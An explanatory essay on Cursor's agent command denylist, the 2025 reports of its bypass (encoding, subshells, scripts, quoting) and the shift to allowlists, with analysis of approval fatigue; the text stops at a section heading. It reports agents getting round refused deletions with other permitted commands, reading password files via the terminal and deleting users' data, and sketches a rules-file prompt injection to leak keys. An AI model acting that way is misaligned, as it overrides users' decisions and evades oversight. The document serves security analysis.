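# Cursor's command denylist: the 2025 bypass reports and the move to allowlists

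## How Cursor's agent came to run commands without asking

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. At first, the agent asked the user before running each command. In December 2024, Cursor added a setting that let the agent run commands without asking, except for those the user had put on a denylist, which still needed approval. In July 2025, the firm Backslash Security showed that an agent could evade the denylist. Cursor 1.3, released that month, replaced it with an allowlist, as Venom noted in *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. With an allowlist, the agent can run only the listed commands without approval.

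### The agent, the shell and the approval prompt

An agent, in this context, is a language model that acts through tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so Cursor connects it to editor functions, which the model calls by writing a request in a fixed form. The editor carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Cursor describes its agent as a combination of instructions that guide its behaviour, tools, and the model the user picks. The tools include file editing, search through the project's code, and the terminal.

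A terminal is a window for typing commands, which a program called a shell interprets and runs. A single line can run a project's tests, install a software package, copy files to a server or delete a folder. The shell runs the line with the user's own permissions, whether a person typed it or a model produced it, so an agent with a terminal can affect far more than the project it is working on.

Cursor's approval prompt shows the user the full terminal command, which the user can run, deny or change first, according to Cursor's documentation for companies. According to its security documentation of October 2025, the agent may by default read files and edit most files in the open project without approval, but needs approval for every terminal command and every call to an external tool. That text is later than the episode, but users were already describing the same prompt for terminal commands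 in December 2024. The difference makes sense because users can undo file edits, but cannot take back a password that a command has sent to a stranger. Cursor advises users to keep projects under version control so that they can restore earlier contents, and *Composer*, an older page of its documentation, describes checkpoints to which the user can return after each round of edits.

The prompt also has a weakness, since it shows the user a command and leaves them to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damage users' files, gives the example of an ordinary build command that starts a chain of scripts, one of which leaks the user's private key and corrupts it. The user who approved the build saw nothing suspicious and has no record of what the command touched.

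### From Yolo Mode to auto-run

Cursor's first agent came with version 0.43, in November 2024 or shortly before. Cursor's *Changelog* describes it as an early version that could choose its own context and use the terminal. On 4 December huangyingw (2024), a user on Cursor's forum, asked for an option to accept all edits and commands automatically. The user was writing code to set up a cloud server, and every cycle of editing and deploying it stopped for approvals. "I would take the risk myself", the user wrote. On 16 December Dan, replying for Cursor, said the company was looking into it and pointed to the next release.

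That release, version 0.44, came out the following day. It introduced Yolo Mode (from "you only live once"), in which "the agent can auto-run terminal commands" (Cursor, 2024). Other changes in the release help explain the demand for it. The agent could now see exit codes, the numbers programs use to report success or failure, and read errors from a linter, a program that checks code for faults. It could therefore work in a loop, changing the code, running the tests, reading the failures and changing the code again. If each round needed approval, someone had to stay at the computer.

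The two lists appeared with Yolo Mode or within days of it. The release notes for 0.44 mention neither. On 22 December, however, Dan wrote in the same forum thread that users could configure which commands should and should not run automatically, and that Cursor blocked destructive commands by default. The changelog for one of the 0.45 updates lists "team-configurable blocklists" but doesn't specify what they block, so the entry may not concern commands. In a separate, undated post, datproto gives the name of the settings field as "Command deny list".

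Version 0.46 widened Yolo Mode's reach by making Agent the default mode and extending the setting to MCP tools. Users had previously chosen between Chat, Composer and Agent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that lets outside programs offer functions to a model, such as access to a database. Soon afterwards, version 0.46.2 let users turn off Yolo Mode for these tools. The agent had to stop after 25 tool calls until the user pressed "continue", but this limit applied regardless of what the calls did.

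By March 2025 users had a third control besides the allowlist and denylist, a field where they could describe in ordinary language what the agent was allowed to run. In *How to enable actual YOLO/Auto-Run mode?*, a thread about version 0.47.8, a user had put the command for creating folders on the allowlist, left the denylist empty and written in the field that all commands were allowed, but the agent still asked before creating a folder. Users in other threads recommended leaving the field empty because text in it seemed to stop the allowlist from working. One of them, in *Can Someone Explain YOLO Mode Exclude List?*, guessed that this was a bug.

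Cursor removed the field in version 0.48, which Cursor's *Chat tabs, Custom modes & Sound notification* (2025) dates to 23 March. Cursor's *0.48.x · Changelog* gives "reliability issues" as the reason and adds that the company had disabled auto-run for all users who had enabled it. The field had been one way to tell the agent what to leave alone, and Cursor removed it four months before it removed the denylist.

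The same notes use the name auto-run, which gradually replaced Yolo Mode, though both names were in use for months. Around version 1.2, shortly before the denylist disappeared, a user in *How to use/enable YOLO Mode?* was still using the old name to ask where to find the setting.

### How users understood the two lists

A September 2025 copy of Cursor's *Tools* documentation mentions "allow/deny lists" that control automatic execution for specific tools, and tells users to configure them as needed. It does not explain how the editor compares a command with an entry. Users worked out a rule for themselves and shared it in the forum.

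The clearest account comes from a participant in the thread *IMPORTANT*, who said that each entry in the denylist or allowlist matches the start of a command. The entry "git" would cover every command that begins with "git", while "git push" would cover only commands that begin with that longer text. When another participant asked how they knew this, since it was not documented, they cited months of daily use with various models. Users in *Auto-Run in Agent Mode* and *Yolo mode not working in Version* similarly advised entering the beginning of a command in the allowlist.

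This is still the users' account, and some of their experiences do not fit it. In the thread *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?*, one user had put git on the allowlist, but the agent still asked for permission to run commands that started with git. Another had allowed a text-search program and was asked for permission when the agent added options to it. Several people in the thread asked Cursor to explain the rule, one of them because they saw the lists as a safety-critical alternative to "babysitting each action of the AI agent". Cursor did not explain it in that thread.

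It was also unclear whether the agent would run a command that was on neither list, which mattered more for safety. If the agent asked for approval first, the denylist had only a minor role, making exceptions to broad allowlist entries. For example, it could hold back one git operation when the allowlist allowed git in general. If the agent ran unlisted commands without asking, the denylist was the only list that held anything back.

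Most of the forum evidence suggests that Cursor asked before running commands that were not on the allowlist. A participant in *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*, a thread from June 2025 or earlier, said that Cursor showed the user any such command. In version 0.49.5, a user who had emptied the allowlist, hoping that everything would then run, had to confirm each command. However, another user in that discussion remembered that early versions ran everything by default. In *Auto-run doesn't work*, one user reported that "everything started working" after they cleared the allowlist, but another, on a later version, saw no such change with an empty allowlist. The behaviour may have depended on the version, on bugs, or on settings that the posts do not mention. Some users clearly wanted the permissive arrangement at issue in July 2025, in which everything runs except a few listed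 commands.

### The companion settings

Besides the lists, the auto-run settings included protections against file deletion, for files outside the project, and for dotfiles. Dotfiles are files whose names begin with a dot, and developers often keep configuration and passwords in them. A participant in *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* recommended using all three protections together with the lists. The deletion setting appeared only once auto-run was active, as a user complained in July 2025 in *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*.

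These protections covered less than their names suggest. Cursor's agent can change a file with the editor's own tools or by running a terminal command. According to a bug report relayed in the July thread, the deletion setting did not stop the agent from deleting files through the terminal. A reply in the later thread *Critical incident* confirms that the protection for files outside the project covers only the tools for editing and writing files. For terminal commands, users depended on the lists and on whatever approval prompts remained. Some also ran Cursor in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds none of their personal files.

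### Why an agent may propose a harmful command

Cursor's security documentation warns that hallucinations and prompt injection may make an AI system behave in unexpected and potentially malicious ways. Forum users described a third cause, in which the agent continues its task after the user has refused a step. Each cause produces a different kind of command, so the distinction matters for the command lists.

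The simplest cause of a harmful command is a mistake by the model, which may confuse one folder with another or act on a fact it has made up (a hallucination). Nobody intends harm, and the command is likely to take an ordinary form that a user would think to put in a denylist.

An agent may also keep pursuing its task after a user refuses an action. A user in *IMPORTANT* reported that, after they refused a deletion, the model achieved the same result with another command that the allowlist permitted. The command did what the task seemed to require, but the user had already refused that result. Participants explained this without assuming ill will. One pointed out that developers train models to be helpful and to act on their own, so a model may look for a workaround when the usual approach fails. Another argued that the model was optimising for the task and lacked the context to recognise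 the harm.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent made an error or was persistently working around an obstacle. The user who started the thread *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* had asked the agent to move part of a project to a different software framework. The agent tried and failed to delete some old files, then ended up deleting almost everything on the computer, including Cursor. The user had turned on none of the protections and had only one command on the denylist. They recovered within hours using copies stored online. This is one person's account, and a participant who replied suggested both a workaround and a hallucination as explanations.

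In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a downloaded project, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one body of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Instructions from the user are a weak defence. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that models do not reliably follow instructions such as a ban on opening a private key, and that an injection can override them entirely.

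The combination of auto-run and the agent's growing access to outside text made this worse. Version 0.46 extended Yolo Mode to MCP tools and also let the agent search the web without an explicit request from the user. More text from strangers now entered the agent's context, while more of its actions could run before anyone reviewed them. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it can word a command to avoid common denylist entries, without needing access to the user's computer.

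## What users and Backslash Security reported, and how Cursor answered

Some weeks before a security company wrote about the problem, users were reporting that denied commands ran anyway. In *IMPORTANT*, the user whose agent had worked around a refused deletion had put the deletion command on the denylist. The user restored the files from version control, took the agent's substitute command off the allowlist, and complained of now having to "babysit" a clean-up job that used to run by itself. The thread dates from early June 2025 at the latest, when sarnowski linked to it on Hacker News in *Claude has learned how to jailbreak Cursor*.

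In July, the user tumeden reported in *Agent Bypasses Denylist* that the agent in version 1.2.1 had started a program despite its being on a long denylist. tumeden wanted the agent to run everything else automatically and had denied this program only because the agent kept starting a server at unwanted moments. The user could not say how to reproduce the fault but thought it looked like "a pretty big security issue". The only reply was that the report had gone to the Cursor team for review.

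In both cases, the agent was working on the user's own task, with no attacker involved and no instructions hidden in a file or web page.

Other reports look more like ordinary bugs. During the Yolo Mode period, datproto denied a command for installing software packages, but the agent kept installing them without asking. Another participant had the same problem with a command that starts a development server. Neither user described the agent disguising anything, so a matching fault or a conflict with another setting is more likely. One participant suspected that the plain-language field for auto-run was the cause, but it was empty.

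In the July 2025 thread *Simplify command denylist/whitelist, make them useful and clear how they work*, a user with an enormous allowlist and a small denylist wrote that denied commands occasionally ran, "although this is thankfully rare". The user had started repeating the prohibitions in the agent's written rules, and called the system a black box that nobody understood.

Other users did not have this problem, including the participant in *IMPORTANT* who explained the matching rule. Their agent sometimes tried a denied command, and Cursor asked for confirmation each time. They conceded that the list was "not 100% possible to enforce", because the model sometimes attempts a workaround and the user's own rules sometimes hint at one. They also observed that people with problems post often and satisfied users seldom do, so the threads show that the list failed for some people but not how often.

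The thread's title calls the agent's behaviour a jailbreak, the usual word for getting an AI system past its restrictions. One participant objected that it was "not exactly a jailbreak", which seems right, since the agent had used a permission the user had given it. A few people reported that the agent similarly read files through the terminal when it could not open them with the editor's own tools. Two of them said it had read, or could read, the kind of file where developers keep passwords.

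### What Backslash Security tested

*The Denylist Delusion* (Naamneh and Gold, 2025), published on 21 July 2025, presents the findings of Backslash Security's research team. The researchers put an ordinary command on the denylist, had the agent run it in an altered form, and watched whether Cursor asked for approval. The commands in their examples were harmless, such as fetching a public web page or printing a word. Cursor ran the command without asking in all four kinds of evasion they found: encoding, subshells, script files and quoting.

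Backslash Security drew its most general claim from the last of these bypasses and presented it, half in jest, as a theorem: for every command on a Cursor denylist, there are infinitely many others that are not on it and do the same thing. A user who finds that one variant got through can add it to the list, but others will always remain, so no finite list could be complete. The argument concerns a list of literal entries that Cursor compares with the text of a command. It would not rule out a check that first worked out what the shell was going to do.

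One working example of each kind is enough to show that an agent could evade the denylist, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the risk was. Naamneh and Gold do not name the model or the version of Cursor, and they do not report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. They also do not say what else the settings contained, which affects how to interpret the result. One user in *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?* started with only denied commands and found that the agent kept stopping for approval until they built up an allowlist as well. With that setup, an altered command would have triggered a prompt because it was unlisted. The Backslash result applies to the permissive setup, in which every unlisted command runs.

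Backslash's researchers described a possible attack but did not demonstrate it in full. It uses rules files, which hold standing instructions for Cursor's agent. Many developers, they write, copy these files from strangers' projects without reading them. A command hidden in such a file could make the agent install malicious software or send out the developer's access keys during normal work. This is plausible and fits what is known about prompt injection, but the tests did not address how often a model would obey such a file or whether the user would notice.

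Naamneh and Gold write throughout about a compromised agent, and concede that the denylist may stop an agent from "naively" running certain commands. The users' forum reports are imprecise, but they describe something the researchers' tests do not show, an uncompromised agent getting around the list while only trying to finish a clean-up.

Backslash also had a product to sell: in the same post, it recommends its own extension as the best way to guarantee safety. It reports no test of the extension, even though it complains near the start of the post that a product that claims to be secure and then fails its users is often worse than one that makes no promises. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the post's sweeping judgements. It is less of a reason to doubt the demonstrations, since other people could have tried them on the same software and, by Backslash's account, Cursor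 acknowledged the problems.

One of the sweeping judgements is that unrestricted command execution makes Cursor's other protections, such as the one against deletion, "worthless". This is nearly true against an attacker who can run any command, because some of those protections covered only the editor's own tools. They could still stop an ordinary mistake made with those tools.

The researchers advised users to switch to the allowlist for the time being and stay vigilant, but said this was necessary rather than sufficient. That caveat was wise, as an attacker could also bypass the allowlist in Cursor versions below 1.3, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities.

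### Cursor's first reply

The only account of Cursor's first reply comes from Naamneh and Gold, who described it in order to rebut it, so the wording and emphasis are theirs. They say Cursor argued that the weakness lay in the user's denylist, not the editor. According to this argument, also denying the shells would have prevented some of the evasions, another entry would have made unauthorised scripts harder to run, and users only needed to review the list carefully.

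The reply depends on the denylist having done what the user told it to do, which was to hold back the commands named in it. It also depends on the evasions having relied on a few programs that a user could name in advance, and on a premise the summary leaves out, that naming those programs was the user's job.

According to NVD, Cursor versions before 1.3 required approval for every terminal call by default, so the denylist affected only users who had changed a setting. Some had pressed Cursor to let them skip approval, including the forum user who offered to take the risk personally. Cursor's October 2025 security documentation advises users to review every command but similarly leaves it to those "who accept the risk" to let the agent run all commands without approval.

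One participant in the forum thread about the refused deletion made a practical suggestion similar to Cursor's. Their first thought was that users would have to block scripts from running automatically, which is the obvious remedy after seeing how the agent got around the list.

Requiring approval for every script, however, would bring back many of the prompts that users had turned on auto-run to avoid, because developers and the agent both do much of their work through scripts. One participant in *IMPORTANT* had written a whole section of rules telling the agent to use scripts for bulk file changes, because they were more efficient than the editor's own tools and did not fail halfway. Cursor itself recommended auto-run for running test suites. Naamneh and Gold partly agree. They accept that people who rely on complicated scripts would not want Cursor to refuse one just because it contains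 a denied command, and they call letting such scripts run desirable "at some level".

### Where Backslash put the blame

Naamneh and Gold answered in two ways. First, they argued that Cursor was unfair to encourage users to rely on the denylist and then blame them when it failed. They compared this to the owner of a building advertised as "secure by default" blaming someone for leaving one of its 500 doors unlocked.

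Whether the comparison is fair depends on what Cursor had advertised. Cursor's documentation of its tools puts the lists under the heading "Guardrails", which is not a promise of security. But the page did not warn that the lists could fail, and a user who enters a command in a field labelled as a denylist can reasonably expect Cursor to block it. "Secure by default" overstates what Cursor claimed for the list, but the criticism that the design gave users false comfort still holds.

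The other answer is that a user could not name the relevant programs in advance. If every entry has endless equivalents, so does the entry for a shell, and a user who follows Cursor's advice has added one more item to a list that still cannot be complete. This is the better of the two arguments because it does not depend on how much care users can fairly be asked to take. If it is right, no amount of care would have been enough against an agent that was trying to get past the list.

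Later in the post, the researchers conclude that the onus is on "end-user organizations" to equip their agents with proper guardrails, and that nobody should expect the protections built into such products to be comprehensive. They refuse to blame the individual developer but place much of the burden on the developer's employer. The distinction is defensible, since a company may have security staff and a budget, but it is also what one would expect from a firm that sells to companies.

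### How much a user could have listed

Most people in the forum wanted modest things from the denylist. The user who opened the thread *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?* wanted the agent to run nearly everything except commands that commit changes to version control or open an interactive console. Some of these commands had more than one usual form, and the user was content to add the variations by hand. Anyone can write such a list, and it will often work for an agent that proposes commands in their ordinary form.

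Because the matching rule was undocumented, it was harder to tell whether an entry had taken effect. In datproto's thread, one participant thought that a program's name ought to cover everything one could do with it, which suggests that in their experience it did not. *Simplify command denylist/whitelist, make them useful and clear how they work* opened with a request for simple patterns and a fixed order for checking the two lists, because the same settings gave different results in different chats for no visible reason. A user who followed Cursor's advice and denied the shells would have had to test whether this worked, and might have had to test it again after an update.

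Users can easily list the commands they fear, but Cursor's advice also required them to think of every program that could run those commands for the agent. That takes some expertise, and although most Cursor users are developers, few would do it before turning on a convenience setting. Nobody could list every equivalent form of a command.

Cursor's reply is somewhat convincing for an agent that makes plain mistakes, because a short list of feared commands catches many of them and the user is best placed to choose those commands. The critics are right about an agent steered by an attacker, and Cursor's reply doesn't hold there. The case in the first forum thread falls between these, since the agent was neither confused nor hijacked. The user had listed the right commands and refused the deletion when asked. One could still argue that they should have allowed less, but it is hard to call them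 careless.

### Cursor's later explanation

Cursor later changed its answer. Naamneh and Gold write that the company acknowledged the issues and "eventually" told them it was deprecating the denylist in version 1.3. They do not date these exchanges, but their post quotes the decision, so Cursor had made it before the post was published. In *Executes commands without permission*, positron was using a build of 1.3.0 dated 23 July, two days after publication.

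Backslash Security wrote in September 2025 that its findings had led Cursor to remove the denylist. Cursor's changelog lists the removal as a security improvement and mentions no researcher. The timing is consistent with Backslash's claim, but users had also been complaining to Cursor since June at the latest, and the company has not said publicly which mattered most.

Cursor explained in passing that September why it had dropped the denylist. In *An option to prevent cursor being allowed to delete at random*, michaelbarton reported that the agent had deleted 226 GB of research data from a folder unrelated to the one it was working in. A Cursor representative replied that the company had previously used a denylist, "but more advanced models found ways around it".

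This explanation no longer blames the user's list but attributes the failure to progress in the models, which is convenient for the company and may be only partly true. One participant in the June thread said that Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, had already done "stuff like this" the year before. If Backslash's argument about endless equivalents is correct, the list was incomplete from the day Cursor introduced it, and better models only made the gap easier to see. The idea that users are responsible also persisted. When another participant in the September thread demanded a way to switch off file deletion altogether, someone replied on Cursor's behalf that users "are in control with the options provided".

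## Denylist and allowlist: what happens to a command nobody thought of

Backslash's argument about endless equivalents matters because, with a denylist, a command that no entry covers runs without approval. With an allowlist, the editor asks the user first. Security specialists call these arrangements default-allow and default-deny, though "deny" is a little strong for a coding agent, since the user can still approve the command.

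The outcome also depends on whether the command is harmful, which gives four cases for each list:

| Command | With a denylist | With an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, harmless | Editor asks, needlessly | Runs |
| Listed, harmful | Editor asks | Runs and does harm |
| Unlisted, harmless | Runs | Editor asks, needlessly |
| Unlisted, harmful | Runs and does harm | Editor asks |

Each list has one case in which a harmful command runs without a prompt. With an allowlist, this happens when the user has permitted the command, either by mistake or through an entry that is too broad, and the user can find that entry by reading the list. With a denylist, it happens when nobody thought to list the command, so rereading the list is little help.

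The table simplifies by treating harm as a fixed property of a command. Writing for Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak point out that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. A single entry for the deletion command covers both the routine deletion of a folder of temporary files and the disastrous deletion of a folder of research data.

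### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security has long had a principle for this choice, called fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. E. Glaser suggested it in 1965, and by 1975 researchers had listed it among eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers.

One argument for the principle is that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things they are protecting, and it is safer if those stay closed. Another is that mistakes are easier to discover. A fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something it should allow, and the person who needed access soon complains, whereas a fault in a mechanism that forbids things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

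The second argument fits the Cursor forum well. Several users complained that the agent still asked about commands on their allowlist, which they noticed because it interrupted them. Users discovered a broken denylist entry only if they happened to see that the command had run. tumeden noticed because a server kept starting at the wrong moment. Nobody would have started a thread about a denied command that ran without a visible trace, so the threads probably undercount this kind of failure.

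The 1975 principles were meant as warnings rather than absolute rules, and one of them can conflict with denying by default. It holds that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. An allowlist that interrupts its user all day may deny by default and still violate this principle.

Sudo, a program that lets chosen users run commands with higher permissions, has the same denylist problem. An administrator can grant a user all commands and then subtract a few. Arch Linux's copy of the sudo manual warns that subtracting commands is "generally not effective" because the user can trivially get around it, and calls such restrictions "advisory at best". Its example rule grants everything except the shells and the program for switching to another account. Naamneh and Gold report that Cursor's first reply to Backslash similarly suggested that users deny the shells.

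Anyone designing a command denylist in 2024 could have found this warning, which was at least two decades old. In February 2002, Long (2002) quoted a version of it from a separate security document on the sudo mailing list and asked whether it applied to a rule that allowed everything except the shells.

The sudo manual's warning is about a person who wants to break the rule, so it applies fully to an agent that an attacker is steering, but much less to one that makes an ordinary mistake.

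A compliance rule from ATO Pathways goes further than the manual and forbids administrators to define permissions by exclusion. The rule has no automatic fix because deleting the exclusions does not make a system safer, and the administrator usually has to rethink which commands to allow. A Cursor user who gave up a denylist faced the same work, since a list of commands to block is little help in working out which commands the agent needs.

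MITRE's public catalogue of common software weaknesses lists the general fault as *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". The entry dates from July 2006, was titled "Incomplete Blacklist" until 2020, and covers products whose protection relies on a list of forbidden inputs that has gaps. MITRE advises developers not to rely exclusively on such lists, to use them only for spotting suspicious activity, and to add protections that recognise good input, such as a list of allowed inputs. It also notes that a list of forbidden inputs may stop a well-known attack but miss a minor variation, which is close to what Backslash's researchers found.

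The entry was written mainly for text from outsiders, such as what a visitor types into a web form, whereas the input in Cursor's case is the command the agent proposes. But the definition places the weakness in the product that relies on the list, and it makes no exception for lists that users write themselves. Read this way, it counts against Cursor's first position, that the weakness lay in the user's denylist.

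The fault is still common. *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links 372 known vulnerabilities to this category. One of them, described in an advisory of 24 August 2026, affects the command-line version of Continue, another coding agent. According to the advisory, an incomplete denylist was the agent's only barrier to destructive shell commands when it ran unattended. The advisory came out more than a year after Cursor dropped its own denylist.

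### Two hundred commands

An example with invented figures shows the drawbacks of each arrangement. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands in a long session. Of these, 150 are routine and on the user's allowlist, 46 are unfamiliar but harmless, and 4 are harmful. The user has thought of 2 of the harmful commands, and the denylist covers only those 2 commands in the session. For now, the example assumes that the editor matches commands to entries perfectly and that the user reads every prompt and refuses exactly the harmful commands.

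| Arrangement | Prompts | Harmful commands that run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 200 | 0 |
| Denylist | 2 | 2 |
| Allowlist | 50 | 0 |
| No check | 0 | 4 |

The allowlist prompts the user 50 times, for the 46 unfamiliar commands and the 4 harmful ones. That is 150 fewer prompts than asking every time, and it is just as safe if the 150 routine commands really are harmless. The denylist removes another 48 prompts but lets 2 harmful commands run.

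The denylist uses the user's time efficiently. Each of its prompts stops a harmful command, whereas the allowlist prompts the user 12.5 times for each harmful command it stops. But the denylist stops only the harmful commands the user foresaw.

An allowlist is also easier to correct with use. If a harmless command is missing from it, the user gets an extra prompt, which is a reminder to add the command, whereas nothing alerts the user to a harmful command missing from the denylist until it has done damage.

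The share of commands that lead to a prompt varies widely. The allowlist in the example stops a quarter of them. Gomes and McPeak mention that some of Cursor's enterprise customers had seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, which would be 80 of the 200, but they do not say which settings produced this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, of which 720 would have interrupted the user in its manual mode, or about 14 in 200. Codex needed so few prompts because it ran most commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network a command can reach, and asked only about actions that had to go outside it. OpenAI calls its figures illustrative and says the ratios depend on the use and the settings.

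The example also assumes that the agent stops after a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for alternatives after a user denies a request. Under a denylist, the alternative is probably unlisted and runs without a prompt, so the user could refuse both listed commands and still suffer all four harms. Under an allowlist, the alternative usually triggers another prompt, unless a broad entry already covers it, as happened to the forum user whose agent replaced a refused deletion with a permitted command.

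### When users stop reading the prompts

The two zeros in the table hold only if the user reads every prompt, and there is good reason to doubt that many users do. People who see the same request many times tend to stop looking at it closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and reports that users accept 93% of its prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

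Approval rates of 93% or 97% don't by themselves show that users are careless, because careful users would approve about that many if nearly all the commands were fine. In the example, a perfectly attentive user who saw all 200 commands would refuse 4 and approve 98%. With the allowlist, the same user would see 50 commands, refuse 4 and approve 92%. In the Codex figures, a separate AI model, rather than a person, judged the 720 actions and approved 713, which also suggests that most requests should be approved.

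Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude Code's plans that users reject, which suggests that people push back when a decision seems to deserve thought. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% is weak evidence that users would spot a dangerous command.

A better measure is how often users refuse a command they should refuse. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they were told it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

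These results probably do not carry over exactly to people at their own computers. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at home. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier, a second model that judges each action before it runs, and the change looked better if human reviewers did poorly.

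In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on his own blog, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant approval requests won't lead to safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Other, less precise evidence supports the same conclusion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, possibly because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and see more prompts. The survey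 relies on self-reports, and its sample was not meant to be representative.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of damage, of which 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little about what the command would do (some reports involved both). Because the study covers only cases that went wrong, it doesn't show how often prompts work.

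Fatigue may not fully explain the approvals either. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent. Someone under pressure to deliver would give the same approvals even when alert.

The table below recalculates the example using results from Anthropic's test. Its counts include harmful commands that the user approved and those that ran without a prompt. The third column uses the average refusal rate of 13.6%. The fourth uses 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for later ones, and assumes the four harmful commands are spread evenly through the session.

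| Arrangement | Harmful runs if the user reads every prompt | Harmful runs at a 13.6% refusal rate | Harmful runs if refusals fall from 17% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Denylist | 2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Allowlist | 0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| No check | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the average refusal rate, a user who sees all four harmful commands refuses an average of about 0.5 commands and approves the other 3.5. With a denylist, two commands run without the user seeing them and the user approves about 1.7 of the other two, so about 3.7 run in total.

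In the last column, the differences between the arrangements nearly vanish. Asking every time does no better than the denylist, even though it produces 198 more prompts, because most of the harmful commands arrive after the user has stopped paying attention. The allowlist does slightly better than both, but the figure overstates its benefit because it is based on the assumption that the user pays attention until the fiftieth prompt. In this example, whether the user reads the prompts matters far more than which list they use.

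Tired users also change their settings. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allowlist rule for shell commands. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules allowing programs that can run almost any code, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

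Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behaviour inside OpenAI. Some users switched to a mode without restrictions, and a sizeable minority allowed every command that began with the name of a common programming language. In the example, one such allowlist entry could cover all 50 commands that would otherwise have prompted the user. The user would still have an allowlist, but all four harmful commands would run, as they would with no check.

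In its newer mode, Claude Code sets aside allowlist rules known to permit almost any code. This remedy brings back the original problem, because it depends on a list of such rules, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### The case for the denylist

The best argument for a denylist is that it rarely interrupts the user, so the user may read each prompt carefully. Each prompt also concerns a command the user has marked as worrying, whereas most prompts under an allowlist concern harmless commands the user has not listed yet.

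How much extra attention would the denylist need to come out ahead? Let *c* be the share of harmful commands that the denylist covers, *a* the share of those that the user refuses when asked, and *b* the share of harmful commands that the same user would refuse under an allowlist. The denylist stops *c* × *a* of the harmful commands and the allowlist stops *b*, so the denylist is safer when

*c* × *a* > *b*.

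In the example, *c* is one half, so the denylist is better only if the user is more than twice as attentive with it. If users refuse 17% of harmful commands under an allowlist, they would have to refuse more than 34% under a denylist. A user who gave full attention to the denylist's two prompts would stop both harmful commands and two others would run, compared with 3.3 under the allowlist, so the denylist is clearly better under these assumptions.

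It is uncertain whether users would be that attentive. Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in six, even early in a session. But the vendor placed the dangerous command among ordinary requests, and the experiment did not test prompts that appear only for commands the testers had flagged in advance. Such prompts might well get more attention.

A denylist also looks better when compared with what its users would otherwise have chosen. In 2024, huangyingw asked Cursor for a way to accept everything, and was not going to approve 50 commands a session. For such a user, the realistic alternative may be no check at all, and in the example a denylist that prompts the user twice can stop as many as 2 of the 4 harmful commands.

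The argument fails when someone chooses commands with the list in mind. For plain mistakes, *c* may be fairly high, but it falls towards zero against an attacker who words commands to match no entry. No prompt appears, so the user's attention makes no difference. With an allowlist, unfamiliar wording leads to a prompt, as long as the editor matches commands correctly. At the refusal rates Anthropic measured, the user would probably approve the command anyway, but they might refuse it.

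Cursor has since used the point about attention against the allowlist. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user objected that the editor preselected Auto-review, a newer mode that relies on a classifier, for people who had deliberately chosen the allowlist. A defender of the design replied that the new mode is safer for most people on the allowlist, who "simply click Run on every command without thinking of the consequences", but gave no figures and conceded that the user was not one of those people.

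## Three kinds of check: the text, the effects, the purpose

The example of the 200 commands assumed that the editor could always tell which commands an entry covers. Cursor could not always do this with its denylist, which is why Backslash's four kinds of evasion worked. Cursor checked a command's text against the list before the command ran. It later added a sandbox, which limits what a running command can touch, and a classifier, which checks whether an action fits what the user asked for.

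### From text to effect

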